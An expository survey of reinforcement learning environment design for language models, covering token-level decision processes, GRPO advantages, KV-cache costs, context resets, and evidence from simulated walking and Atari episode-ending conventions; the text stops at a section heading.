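# The reinforcement learning environment as a design choice in training language models

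## What a reinforcement learning environment is when the learner is a language model

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number, called a reward, that scores the outcome, and changes so that well-scored actions become more likely. Researchers developed the method on games, robots and industrial control, and it is now a standard stage in training language models to reason through math and programming problems. The environment is what the learner acts on, defined by the rules that determine what the learner sees, what follows each action, where an attempt starts, when it ends and what earns a reward. In chess, the environment is the board, the opponent and the rules. The environment is harder to identify when a language model works on a math problem, because only the model and its own writing seem to be present.

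A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The example from here on is the question of what remainder 2¹⁰⁰ leaves when divided by 7. Starting from 2¹, the remainders of the powers of 2 repeat in the cycle 2, 4, 1. Since 100 is one more than a multiple of three, the answer is 2.

### The parts of a decision process

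The vocabulary comes from the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in the field's usual textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018). At each step the learner receives a state, chooses an action, and then receives a reward (a single number) and a new state. The policy is the rule for choosing actions, and it maps each state to a probability for each action. The transition is the rule that produces the next state. An episode is one complete attempt, and each episode begins from either a fixed starting state or one drawn from a starting-state distribution. A rollout is the record of what the policy did in one episode. Training aims to maximize the average total reward per episode.

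Together these parts form a Markov decision process. "Markov" refers to the Markov property, which means that the current state predicts what follows as well as the full history would. The positions of the pieces on a chessboard almost have this property, but the right to castle also depends on whether the king and the rook have moved before, which the positions don't show. Adding that fact to the state fixes the problem. Sutton and Barto therefore treat the property as a restriction on the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future.

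They also define the boundary between the learner and the environment: anything the learner cannot change at will belongs to the environment. A robot's motors are therefore part of the environment, and so is the computation of the reward, even when the learner fully understands how it works.

### Answering a question token by token

For the remainder question, the policy is the language model and the starting state is the prompt, meaning the question plus any instructions. An action is the choice of one token. The transition appends that token to the text. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, set this out formally. With x for the prompt, s for states and a for actions:

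- s₀ = x
- sₜ₊₁ = sₜ followed by aₜ

The transition is deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the policy's choice of tokens. If the policy begins with "Powers", the state becomes the question followed by "Powers", and the policy chooses again. Some dozens of tokens later, the text includes the cycle 2, 4, 1, the final answer 2, and a special end-of-sequence token, which ends the episode. A checker compares the answer with the stored one and, because they match, gives a reward of 1. Every earlier token earned 0. The starting-state distribution is the collection of training problems, and every episode begins from a bare prompt.

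The model only supplies probabilities for the next token. Software around it draws a token, appends it to the text and feeds the longer text back in. The policy cannot prevent the token from being appended, so by the textbook's rule that step belongs to the environment. *The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025) notes that this environment is so simple that papers often leave it out. The paper calls it LongCoT, after "long chain of thought"; a more descriptive name is the standard long-reasoning environment. Papers on different subjects take it as given. For example, *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026), which is about estimating the worth of partial answers, defines state, action and transition in the same way in a few lines of preliminaries.

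The standard environment has the Markov property simply because its state keeps every token, so no earlier history is left out that could add information. The property is no longer guaranteed if the software deletes text. If it deleted the line in which the policy had noted the cycle of three, the probabilities of the next tokens would shift, and the shortened text would no longer predict how the original attempt continues. Deleting other text, such as a false start that the policy had already abandoned, would do no harm. The append rule keeps both kinds of text, so each action makes the state one token longer, and the rule sets no upper limit. Aghajohari and colleagues built an alternative called Delethink, which holds the state to a fixed size by clearing most of the text at intervals.

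### Rewards from a checker

*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for this kind of training. The earlier practice, reinforcement learning from human feedback, scored answers with a reward model, a second network that imitates human preferences. *Tulu 3* replaced that network with a function that returns a fixed positive amount if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. This score is less noisy than a learned one, but it has narrower uses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, points out that it needs tasks with objectively checkable results, may seldom give the learner a positive signal because correct answers can be very rare, and usually captures only a narrow notion of quality. In the remainder question, for example, a policy that guessed blindly among the numbers 0 to 6 would be right one time in seven,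 and the checker would give each correct guess the same reward as a proof.

A single 0 or 1 then has to change the probabilities of perhaps thousands of tokens. The usual way is to compute an advantage, a number for how much better an action turned out than expected, and to push the probability of that action up or down in proportion. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), gets its expectation from a value model, a further network that predicts the reward from each partial answer. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) objected that this network is typically about as large as the policy, and that it is hard to make accurate at every token when only the last token receives a score. The paper's replacement, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has no value model. It samples several answers to the same question and compares them with one another:

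advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the policy answers the remainder question four times and gets it right once. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

| Answer given | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

Every token of the correct answer gets the advantage 1.73, and every token of the other three gets −0.58. The update raises or lowers token probabilities accordingly. A clipping rule limits how much changing any token's probability can improve the loss, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model. Because all tokens in an answer get the same advantage, credit assignment (working out which actions earned the reward) is about as coarse as it could be. If the correct answer contained a pointless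 detour, the detour's tokens would get the same advantage as those of the step that found the cycle, and only averaging over many samples could separate the two.

Dividing by the standard deviation has side effects. If two of the four answers had been right, each right answer would have received an advantage of 1, less than the lone success received above. One success in sixteen would receive 3.87. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the division gives extra weight to questions that the model gets nearly all right or nearly all wrong. When all the answers score the same, the numerator is zero and the model learns nothing from the group; implementations add a small constant to avoid dividing zero by zero. *OR Else* (2026) observes that GRPO's advantages also depend on a convention. Dividing by three instead of four inside the standard deviation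 would change the figures in the table to 1.5 and −0.5. The variant Dr. GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation and keeps only the difference from the mean. Han and Hu show that its estimate differs from an unbiased one only by the constant factor (G − 1)/G, where G is the number of answers in the group, and the learning rate absorbs that factor.

The best-known use of the recipe is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained from a base model without first showing it worked examples. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers to each. The checker compared final answers in mathematics and ran test cases on code, and the model earned an additional reward for placing its reasoning between the right tags. Its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and its answers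 grew steadily longer. The environment also included a cap on answer length, which DeepSeek raised from 32,768 tokens to 65,536 at step 8,200. DeepSeek reports that both accuracy and length jumped as a result. It was still using GRPO in 2026 to train the specialist models behind its V4 series.

### What a growing state costs

Nearly all leading language models use attention, an operation that compares each new token with every token before it. The thousandth token needs about a thousand comparisons, and a whole answer of n tokens needs roughly n²/2, so an answer ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many. *DeepSeekMath* capped answers at 1,024 tokens in early 2024. An answer that fills the later cap of 65,536 is 64 times as long as one that fills the 1,024-token cap and needs about 4,100 times as many comparisons.

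Memory use also grows, but only in proportion to the text's length. To avoid repeating earlier work, the software stores two sets of numbers for each token, called keys and values, in a key-value cache. Later tokens are matched against the keys, and the values hold the information passed to those tokens. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) gives the cache's size as 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × tokens × bytes per number. For Llama-3-70B, a widely used open model, this is 327,680 bytes per token. A text of 128,000 tokens takes 42 gigabytes, and one of a million tokens takes 328 gigabytes, more than the combined memory of four Nvidia H100 chips.

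GRPO multiplies the memory needed because it generates many answers to each question, and each answer has its own cache. With Llama-3-70B, the cache for a 65,536-token answer takes up about 21 gigabytes, and the caches for sixteen such answers take up about 344. As answers get longer, fewer fit on a chip together and generation slows down. Aghajohari and colleagues found that even with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, the cache for a single million-token answer fills an H100.

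These figures apply to long reasoning, and an answer to the remainder question would stay far below them. The other layers of the network need the same amount of computation for every token, and in that 1.5-billion-parameter model they need more than attention does until the text reaches about 32,000 tokens. Better architectures have also reduced the computation and memory required. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) still calls the quadratic complexity of ordinary attention a fundamental constraint on longer reasoning, but at a million tokens the larger V4 model needs only 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the cache of its predecessor V3.2, largely because it compresses the cached entries. The cache still grows with the text, though more slowly, so computation and memory remain a reason to avoid an ever-growing state, but a weaker one.

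### Agents with a world outside the text

When a model answers the remainder question, the text it is given contains the complete state. For an agent, meaning a model that calls tools such as a terminal, a browser or an email account, part of the state is in files, databases and web pages. For example, an agent might read a settings file and then run a program that rewrites the file without reporting the change. The agent's text still shows the old contents. The text would be the same if the program had left the file alone, so the text alone isn't enough to predict what the next command will return, even if the software has kept every token.

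*ClawEnvKit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates practice environments in which agents handle tasks like sending email and scheduling meetings. The possible states are effectively endless for the agent, since any text might turn up, but for the builder the state is just the contents of a few small databases behind imitation services. The transitions are uncertain because the services return random errors on a quarter of calls. The checker can't rely on the agent's text alone, so it reads the services' log of what happened and gives no credit for an email the agent only described sending.

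Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues (2026), in *State-Centric Decision Process*, go further and argue that browsers and terminals supply no usable state. They emit raw text, with no indication of which parts matter or when the task is complete. What matters depends on the goal. Two histories may be interchangeable for writing a summary but differ in a way that is crucial for paying at a checkout. A state detailed enough for every possible goal would be close to the complete history. This is an argument against a short state that serves every goal, but a short state may still be enough for a single known task. Most agents act on the raw history, which Jeong and colleagues concede works in practice. When the history grows too long, many agents use compaction, which replaces the old text with a summary.

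### How an episode ends, and three meanings of "reset"

An episode terminates when the task itself is over, as when the policy answers the remainder question and emits the end-of-sequence token. It is truncated when a limit that is not part of the task cuts it off, such as a cap on tokens or a timeout on an agent's run. For reasoning models the usual limit is the thinking budget, the maximum number of reasoning tokens the model may produce in one episode. Formal accounts differ on how to treat the limit. Han and Hu's process ends only at the end-of-sequence token, and practitioners impose a maximum length to guarantee that it ends. *Hista and Numca* (2026) counts reaching the maximum length as a terminal state. In the training runs of Aghajohari and colleagues, a correct answer within the budget earns 1 and everything else earns 0. A policy that was one line away from the right remainder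 when the budget ran out would get the same score as one that wrongly answered 5, which can distort what the policy learns.

"Reset" is a more confusing term, because the literature uses it for three different operations. A context reset clears the model's text in the middle of an episode, and the episode continues from a shorter text. The text that is kept is the carryover. For the remainder question, it might be the prompt and the note that the remainders repeat every three powers. A restart begins a new rollout from a chosen intermediate state rather than the original prompt. A trainer could save the text at the point where the policy has found the cycle and sample twenty fresh continuations from there, which changes the starting-state distribution without deleting anything. An environment reset returns the outside world to its starting condition, as when someone puts the objects back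 in a robot's workspace or software restores a code repository to its original version. Li and colleagues do the equivalent by giving every task its own isolated container with freshly loaded data.

In a pure text problem, the text is the entire state, so a trainer can save and reload it exactly, and resetting or restarting the environment takes little work. With an agent, reloading the text restores only what the agent has read and written. Restarting a half-finished programming task also requires a copy of the repository as it stood at that moment. Without that copy, the agent resumes with a record of edits that the repository no longer contains.

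## The argument that the environment is a choice

Aghajohari and colleagues describe the environment of a reasoning model as "often treated as fixed" and argue that redesigning it is a way to make progress. Their argument rests on four premises:

1. Every training run fixes a state, a transition rule, a starting point and an end.
2. Reasoning models inherited these settings from ordinary text generation. Nobody selected them by comparing alternatives.
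3. With the target task held fixed, other settings change what the model learns or what the training costs.
4. Some of those gains are not available as cheaply by changing the algorithm, the reward, the data or the architecture.

The first premise is true almost by definition, because software that generates rollouts has to give the model some text, do something with each new token, begin somewhere and stop at some point. But some choices in a formal account are only choices of description. *REINFORCE*, Wolfe's guide to training algorithms, explains that either a single token or the entire completion can count as the action. In the second case, an episode lasts one step and the problem becomes a contextual bandit, in which the learner sees a context, chooses once and receives a reward. Switching between the two descriptions doesn't change the tokens that the model reads or writes. The argument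 is about settings that do change them, such as whether the software deletes text.

The second premise, a historical claim, holds better for the state than for the end of the episode. Language models first learn by predicting each token from everything before it, and the standard environment likewise appends each new token to the state. When long answers began to take a lot of compute, most researchers changed something else. Aghajohari and colleagues list training in stages that limit how often the model writes long answers, rewards that favor shorter correct answers, and methods that cut reasoning off early, all of which kept the append rule. That rule is a reasonable default because it needs no extra software and discards nothing, and companies may have compared alternatives without publishing the results. DeepSeek, however, raised the cap on answer length partway through training R1-Zero,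 so at least one team treated the cap as a setting to adjust.

*Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL* (2024), a position paper, points out that popular robot-learning benchmarks include task-specific choices of observations, actions and rewards that make them artificially easy. A researcher who uses such a benchmark to compare two algorithms inherits its designers' choices.

### What counts as changing the environment

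Under Sutton and Barto's definition, the environment includes the computation of the reward and the distribution of starting prompts. If environment design included both, the argument would be trivial, because everyone agrees that rewards and data matter. The more interesting claim is that the rest of the environment matters even when the questions and the test for a correct answer stay the same.

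| Kind of change | What it alters | Example with the remainder question |
|---|---|---|
| Reward design | The score for a finished rollout | Half credit for finding the cycle |
| Choice of problems | Which questions the model practices on | More questions about remainders |
| Curriculum | The order of the questions | Small powers of 2 before 2¹⁰⁰ |
| Architecture | How the network turns text into probabilities | Each token attends only to the last 50 |
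| Deployment scaffold | The software around a finished model | A request for a summary, added after training |
| Environment design, in the narrow sense | What the policy sees during training, and where an attempt starts and stops | Deleting all but the last line every 100 tokens |

Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, notes that most research uses predefined reward functions, so many researchers never have to write one. Even so, reward design has a large literature. *Automatic Environment Shaping* argues that attempts to automate environment design have focused too narrowly on rewards. Some cases fit two rows of the table. For example, a curriculum that starts the policy from nearly finished solutions changes where an attempt begins, so it also counts as environment design.

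The same piece of software can be a scaffold or part of the environment, depending on when it runs. Suppose a program prompts the model to summarize its work whenever the text gets long, then deletes everything else. If the program runs only after training, no reward has depended on a summary, and the model summarizes as well as its earlier training allows. If it also runs during training, a summary that leaves out the cycle of three will tend to lead to wrong answers, and the updates will make such summaries less likely.

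A scaffold alone can still improve accuracy considerably. Aghajohari and colleagues trained a model in the standard environment with a budget of 24,000 tokens, then applied context resets only at test time. The model's accuracy on the 2025 AIME rose by nearly 4 points, almost as much as it had gained from all its reinforcement learning. They suspect that the short context made the model behave as if it had plenty of budget left, and report that the effect disappeared with a context of 16,000 tokens.

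### A sliding window compared with a context reset

A sliding attention window also limits how far back each token can attend. With a window of 4,000 tokens, each token attends only to the 4,000 before it. A plain window eventually moves past the question, so implementations often let every token attend to the prompt or include some layers with full attention.

In an appendix, Aghajohari and colleagues explain how this differs from their method. A window changes the network's pattern of attention while the text continues without a break. The network computed the keys and values of recent tokens when earlier tokens were still in view, so they can carry information about text that has since left the window. A reset clears the cache, and the network reads the carryover again with only the question before it. If the policy found the cycle 2, 4, 1 long ago, a windowed model may still hold some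 trace of it internally, but after a reset the cycle is lost unless the carryover mentions it.

The two methods are compatible, since a model with windowed attention can also work under context resets. The distinction between them depends on what counts as the state. Aghajohari and colleagues sketch an environment whose state is a fixed-size key-value cache instead of text. Dropping old cache entries would then be a state transition, so something very like a sliding window would count as environment design. To their knowledge, nobody had built such a system, which would need custom GPU code for both training and generation.

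### What other settings change, and at what price

Several experiments support the third premise. In *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, Yuan and Xie (2026) kept the reinforcement learning algorithm the same and raised a model's score on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban from 2.5 to 76.1 by giving it an explicit current state instead of its history. Delethink matched the accuracy of the standard environment with a 70% smaller cache. Other settings can also change behavior. In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri and colleagues (2026) trained models whose answers could depend only on their written reasoning. Corrupting that reasoning lowered log-probabilities more in these models than in matched models without the restriction, which suggests that the restricted models relied more on what they had written.

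The fourth premise has less direct support. A reward that favors short answers saves computation, but the computation needed for a long answer still grows quadratically with its length. Windowed attention would fix the growth rate, but it requires changing the network. These arguments rest on growth rates. In their main experiments, Aghajohari and colleagues compared Delethink with standard runs at budgets of 24,000 and 8,000 tokens, and did not train a model with a length penalty or a windowed network for comparison. They have shown that changing the environment is one efficient way to get the savings, but not that it is the most efficient.

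### The relabeling objection

When Aghajohari and colleagues published their paper at the ICLR conference in 2026, they called Delethink "a thinking algorithm" and left out the formal account of it as a changed environment. The method was the same. This invites the objection that "environment" is only a label, and the objection has an exact form. Let h be the full text of an attempt so far, and let f(h) be the part that a chunked environment would leave in view. Now go back to the standard environment, where nothing disappears, and define a new policy:

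new policy(next token | h) = old policy(next token | f(h))

The new policy receives the whole text and ignores whatever the chunked environment would have deleted. Because Delethink deletes text at fixed token counts, f depends only on the text. Every possible answer has the same probability and reward under both descriptions, and the training updates are also the same. The redesigned environment is therefore equivalent to the old one with a restricted policy.

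This problem also arises in reinforcement learning theory. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, observes that a pre-processing step can belong to either the agent or the environment. The optimal value function, which gives the best total reward obtainable from each state, then depends on where one places the boundary, and the same analysis can yield different guarantees for equivalent formulations. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines agents and environments symmetrically, so swapping actions with observations turns every agent into an environment. Sutton and Barto's rule, that whatever the agent can't change at will belongs to the environment, doesn't settle where the boundary lies either. It places the software that deletes text in the environment, because the policy can't stop the deletion, but it also places the policy's own attention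 pattern there, which most people would call part of the model.

Jiang's remedy was to build an analysis whose assumptions and guarantees hold wherever the boundary between agent and environment is drawn. The fourth premise needs similar treatment. As stated, it doesn't distinguish changing the environment from changing the architecture, because deleting text and restricting the policy's view are the same change. It can be narrowed to the claim that changes to the algorithm, reward or data won't remove the quadratic growth if the model still reads its full history. As an engineering matter, a few lines in the rollout software are still easier to write than a new attention mechanism, and they work with existing models.

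The relabeling also limits claims about accuracy. A policy that sees the full text can ignore part of it, so the best possible full-view policy must score at least as well as the best restricted one. If deleting text improves accuracy, it must do so by making a good policy easier to find or easier for a real network to carry out. Aghajohari and colleagues speculate that models may reason better in short contexts because most of their pretraining used short texts. Better training on long contexts could shrink that advantage.

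The objection is much weaker against changes to where an episode starts. Restarting from the point where the policy has just found the cycle lets it practice from a state that it might seldom reach from the bare prompt. Hiding part of the text from a policy that always starts at the prompt would not provide that practice.

### How much reinforcement learning is left

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only*, criticize two structural assumptions in the standard formulation. The state is just the sequence of past actions, and every token gets an equal share of the final reward. Together, they argue, these assumptions reduce the decision process to a contextual bandit, in which the prompt is the context and the whole answer is the single choice. Generating tokens is merely how the model assembles that choice. The paper's conference abstract more bluntly describes a process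 that "doesn't quite need the RL/GRPO apparatus".

Their derivation starts from GRPO's objective. They drop the penalty for drifting from the reference model and assume that no token has reached the clipping limits. Because the advantage is the same for every token in an answer, it moves outside the sum over tokens, which leaves the average over the group of

(Aᵢ / Lᵢ) × (rᵢ₁ + rᵢ₂ + … )

Here Aᵢ is the advantage of answer i and Lᵢ is its length. Each r is a token's probability under the policy being updated, divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the answer. Following the gradient of this expression raises the log-probability of tokens in correct answers and lowers that of tokens in incorrect ones. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate approved text, also raises log-probabilities. Samineni and colleagues conclude that GRPO is close to a loop in which the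 model writes answers, a checker sorts them, and the model trains on the result. They call this filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning.

The claim was tested on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Models trained on GSM8K were also tested on the harder MATH-500. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

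| Model and test | GRPO | Filtered, correct and incorrect answers | Filtered, correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 78.2 | 76.4 | 75.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 71.4 | 65.9 | 53.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 84.6 | 83.5 | 82.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Countdown | 56.0 | 54.9 | 56.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH-500 | 34.0 | 49.4 | 48.6 |

The scores on GSM8K are close, but GSM8K is a weak test. Qwen-2.5-1.5B reached 76.0 there after training only on its incorrect answers, a method that scored zero on Countdown. If nearly any update helps, similar scores are weak evidence that two methods are equivalent. The gaps elsewhere are larger and go in both directions. On MATH-500, the Llama model scored lower after GRPO than the 40.8 it scored before training.

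One reply to the theory is that every policy-gradient method weights the log-probabilities of sampled actions by how good the outcome was, so a resemblance to weighted supervised learning is not unique to language models. The supervised version in these experiments also keeps much of GRPO's machinery, including fresh samples from the current policy, probability ratios and clipping. It mainly replaces the computed advantages with weights of equal size. Samineni and colleagues themselves attribute the method's value to exploring with the current policy and filtering by outcome. Whether to call that reinforcement learning is partly a matter of taste. *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (2025) gives some independent support for the comparison, since it found that supervised and reinforcement training change a model's weights in nearly the same way, but it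 also cites earlier evidence that reinforcement learning generalizes better.

Of the two assumptions, the algebra needs only the equal advantages, which are a matter of credit assignment. Delethink changes the state but still gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so the same derivation applies to each chunk. The derivation would fail with a value model that scores partial answers, even if the software never deleted a token. A new state rule can therefore change what a model learns while the update still resembles supervised learning.

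Answer length is a similar case. Because GRPO divides by Lᵢ, an incorrect answer with an advantage of −0.58 receives a penalty of 0.0058 per token if it is 100 tokens long, but only 0.00058 if it is 1,000 tokens long. In the Countdown runs with Qwen-2.5-1.5B, incorrect answers eventually became much longer under GRPO, while correct ones became only slightly longer. Samineni and colleagues think this bias is the main reason answers grow during training, whereas DeepSeek attributed the growth to R1-Zero learning to reflect and check its work. Results from one small model on one puzzle can't settle that dispute. The variant Dr. GRPO removes the division by length, which corrects the bias in the algorithm without changing the environment.

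### Whether designed structure lasts

Machine learning researchers often worry that structure built in by hand helps small models but stops helping as models grow. Some of the evidence on context resets fits that pattern. Aghajohari and colleagues applied resets, without any further training, to three sizes of the same model family. On the 2025 AIME, accuracy rose by 5.5 points at 1.5 billion parameters and by 8.2 points at 7 billion, then fell by 0.4 points at 14 billion. They lacked the computing power to train larger models with resets, so their work doesn't show whether training would restore the gain.

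Even if the accuracy gains disappear, the savings could remain at any model size, though compressed caches like that of DeepSeek's V4 models make them smaller. The worry also applies more to some environments than to others. A reset rule sets when text disappears but leaves the model to learn what to write before then, whereas an environment that supplies a puzzle's current board has much more human knowledge built in. *Automatic Environment Shaping* proposes automating the design work and testing algorithms in unshaped environments, but warns that optimizing observations, actions and rewards together is a difficult, non-convex problem.

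## Evidence from simulated walking and video games

The premise that other settings change what a model learns is easiest to test on simulated robots and old video games, where training takes little compute. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) kept the learning algorithm fixed, changed one feature of the environment at a time, and measured how well simulated bodies learned to walk.

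The bodies came from the PyBullet physics simulator. Hopper has one leg, Walker2D has two, Ant has four, HalfCheetah is a flat running animal, and Humanoid is a human figure. At each step the policy receives measurements such as joint angles and speeds, then sets a torque (a turning force) at each joint. It earns reward for moving forward and staying upright, minus a small penalty for effort. An episode ends after 1,000 steps or, for every body except HalfCheetah, when the body falls.

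The algorithm, TD3, trains an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which predicts the total future reward after an action. The actor shifts toward actions for which the critic predicts high reward. Reda and colleagues ran each experiment ten times, using the same set of random seeds for every experiment, and averaged the results.

### Where the walker starts

In the standard version of these tasks, every episode begins from nearly the same pose. Reda and colleagues varied the starting pose more widely by drawing each joint's angle uniformly from a fraction κ of the joint's full range. They then tested policies trained at each value of κ, including the narrow start (κ = 0).

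| Body | κ in the test | Score if trained on that range | Score if trained from the narrow start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | 0 | 2,459 | same policy |
| Walker2D | 0.3 | 2,359 | 644 |
| Walker2D | 0.5 | 1,793 | 199 |
| Walker2D | 1 | 585 | 10 |
| Hopper | 0.3 | 1,358 | 761 |
| Ant | 1 | 3,139 | 1,647 |
| HalfCheetah | 1 | 2,002 | 2,118 |

The narrowly trained Walker2D policy lost more than 90% of its score when starting poses covered half the joint range, while a policy trained on that range kept most of its score. HalfCheetah was barely affected, and its narrowly trained policy even did slightly better on the wide test. Reda and colleagues suggest that Ant and HalfCheetah are stable once they drop to the ground, so different starting poses soon lead to similar states. That explanation fits HalfCheetah better than Ant, whose narrowly trained policy scored about half as much as the broadly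 trained one.

Training with wide starts made the policy more robust but slowed learning, because early experience is scattered over very different situations and the policy gets little practice in any of them. Final scores were also lower for most bodies, but those scores come from tests with wide starts, which are harder. The results table doesn't include tests of broadly trained walkers starting from the standard pose, so it doesn't show how much skill they lost on the original task.

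*Automatic Environment Shaping* also found that the effect of a design choice depends on the robot's body. It removed one hand-made design choice at a time from three robot tasks, then tested the trained policies in an environment with none of those choices. When training used a single starting state, a robot hand's score fell from 38,777 to 0 and a humanoid's fell from 7,554 to 5,735, while a four-legged robot's improved slightly, from −45 to −17.

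### Adding information to the state

Reda and colleagues tested several kinds of extra information for the policy, and most made little difference. Because walking is cyclic, they added a phase variable, a clock that runs from 0 to 2π over each stride, and fed its sine and cosine into every layer of the networks to make the networks more likely to use it. Hopper learned faster but ended at about the same score, and HalfCheetah didn't improve at all. Adding the joints' positions in space, which the policy could in principle compute from the joint angles, sped up learning for Humanoid but had a negligible effect on Walker2D. Removing the flags that show which feet are touching the ground hurt Ant's performance but made no difference to the final scores of Hopper, Walker2D and HalfCheetah.

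One change to the state made learning worse. Reda and colleagues took a trained policy, removed its output layer, and used the remaining layers to convert the raw measurements into the state for a new policy. The new policy learned at the usual speed at first, but its performance leveled off earlier. They attribute this to the old network having specialized in the states a good walker visits and representing other states poorly.

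Extra information can also harm training. *Investigating the Impact of Observation Space Design Choices* (2025) trained 110 agents to steer one spacecraft around another and inspect it. Some added sensors made the behavior more consistent and closer to optimal, but a sensor that counted the points already inspected slowed learning and produced worse policies. Since a policy can ignore the counter, the harm must come from the learning process. The choice of reference frame had little effect.

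These are small changes to a state that already worked, but a larger change can determine whether the task is learnable at all. When *Automatic Environment Shaping* replaced the humanoid's selected and rescaled measurements with the simulator's entire raw state, the score fell from 7,554 to 0.

### Actions, rewards and standing still

Action repeat applies each action the policy chooses for several simulator steps, so the policy decides less often. Reda and colleagues got the best results for Walker2D and Hopper with no repetition, for Ant with each action lasting two steps, and for Humanoid with three or four. HalfCheetah was again insensitive to the setting. Because the algorithm updates the networks once per decision, a repeat of four also means a quarter as many updates over the same simulated time. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of fewer decisions from the effect of fewer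 updates.

They also changed what an action means. Instead of a torque, the policy could output a target angle for each joint, and a simple controller would compute the torque:

torque = −k₁ × (current angle − target angle) − k₂ × joint speed

Here k₁ and k₂ are constants set by hand. Target angles often gave faster early learning but could lead to a lower final score. A constant set of targets can hold a standing pose, which earns the reward for staying upright, so the policy can settle there and never discover walking. This problem was worst for Walker2D. To get it moving, Reda and colleagues first trained it from a wide range of starting poses (κ = 0.3) for 180,000 interactions and then switched to the standard start. Earlier work had found target angles clearly better than torques, but its policy imitated a recorded motion, which already supplied sensible targets.

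A high survival bonus, the reward for staying upright, had a similar effect. Reda and colleagues trained Walker2D with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 per step and left the bonus out of the test score. The default of 1 scored far higher than the others. With no bonus, a basic gait was too hard to discover and the walker tended to fall forward. With a bonus of 5, it learned to balance and never stepped. The bonus is part of reward design rather than environment design in the narrow sense, but it changes how other settings affect training. Target angles made standing easy, which mattered only because the bonus rewarded standing.

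Reda and colleagues based their analysis of torque limits on earlier PPO experiments that multiplied the default limits by factors from 0.6 to 1.6. Higher limits led to more reward, and below a certain limit the body failed to walk. High limits also tend to produce unnatural movement, so the researchers suggest starting with high limits and lowering them during training.

### Ending an Atari episode at each lost life

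How episodes ended also mattered in these robot tasks. Reda and colleagues got better results, especially for Ant and HalfCheetah, by not treating the 1,000-step limit as a true ending. In *Automatic Environment Shaping*, removing the rule that stops an episode when the robot fails (by dropping the object, for instance) cut the hand's score to 0 and the humanoid's to 705. The paper describes early stopping as helpful in all three tasks, but the four-legged robot's score hardly changed, from −45 to −43.

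Many Atari games give the player several lives and end when the last one is lost. Wrappers, the layers of software between the game and the learner, can instead report the end of an episode at each lost life. In *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Castro (2025) found that this option is off by default in the popular libraries Gymnasium and Dopamine but on by default in Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL. Two researchers who run the same algorithm on the same game may therefore be training in different environments without knowing it.

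The effect is easiest to follow in the deep Q-network (DQN), the algorithm that made Atari a standard test. DQN learns to predict the total future reward of each action by training toward a target:

- if the episode continues: target = reward + γ × best predicted value in the next state
- if the episode ends: target = reward

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a player drops the ball in Breakout with two lives left and could still score 100 points. If the episode ends only at "game over", the target for that mistake includes a discounted share of those points, so the mistake seems to do little harm. If the episode ends when a life is lost, the target is 0. *Observe and Look Further* (2018) notes that ending the episode at a lost life makes the agent risk-averse.

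Castro trained DQN both ways, with five runs for each setting, and found that the choice can have a large effect on scores. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex, 2017) had earlier compared the settings in two games. In Breakout, ending at each lost life made scores rise much faster at first. The other version reached similar scores about halfway through training, but with much higher variance. In Seaquest, a more complex game, ending at each lost life gave better scores throughout.

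Ending an episode when the player loses a life doesn't help in every game. *Dopamine* (Castro, Moitra and colleagues, 2018) found gains in some of the simpler games but cited earlier evidence of harm in others. It also found that the setting mattered less for DQN than for newer algorithms. The published results for the original DQN and three well-known successors all used this setting, whereas the Dopamine library by default ended episodes only at "game over". In a variant used in some later work, the learner receives the ending signal but the game continues. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) compared scores with and without that signal on three games and concluded that the two kinds of result aren't comparable.

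Roderick and colleagues also object on theoretical grounds to ending an episode when a life is lost. In Breakout, the next episode then begins with whatever bricks are left, so the distribution of starting states depends on how well the policy has been playing. This violates the assumption of a fixed starting distribution. Roderick and colleagues call it a loss of the Markov property, which is less precise because the remaining bricks are visible on the screen. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) recommends ending episodes only at "game over", partly because the number of lives is game-specific information that a general learner shouldn't need.

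Wrappers also determine what the policy receives as the state. A single frame of Breakout shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. By default, the common wrappers hold each action for four frames and give the policy its last four observations together. Changing either number greatly affected DQN's scores in Castro's experiments. Castro concludes that the screen is only a partial observation of the game's state, and asks researchers to report such settings.

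### Searching for an environment automatically

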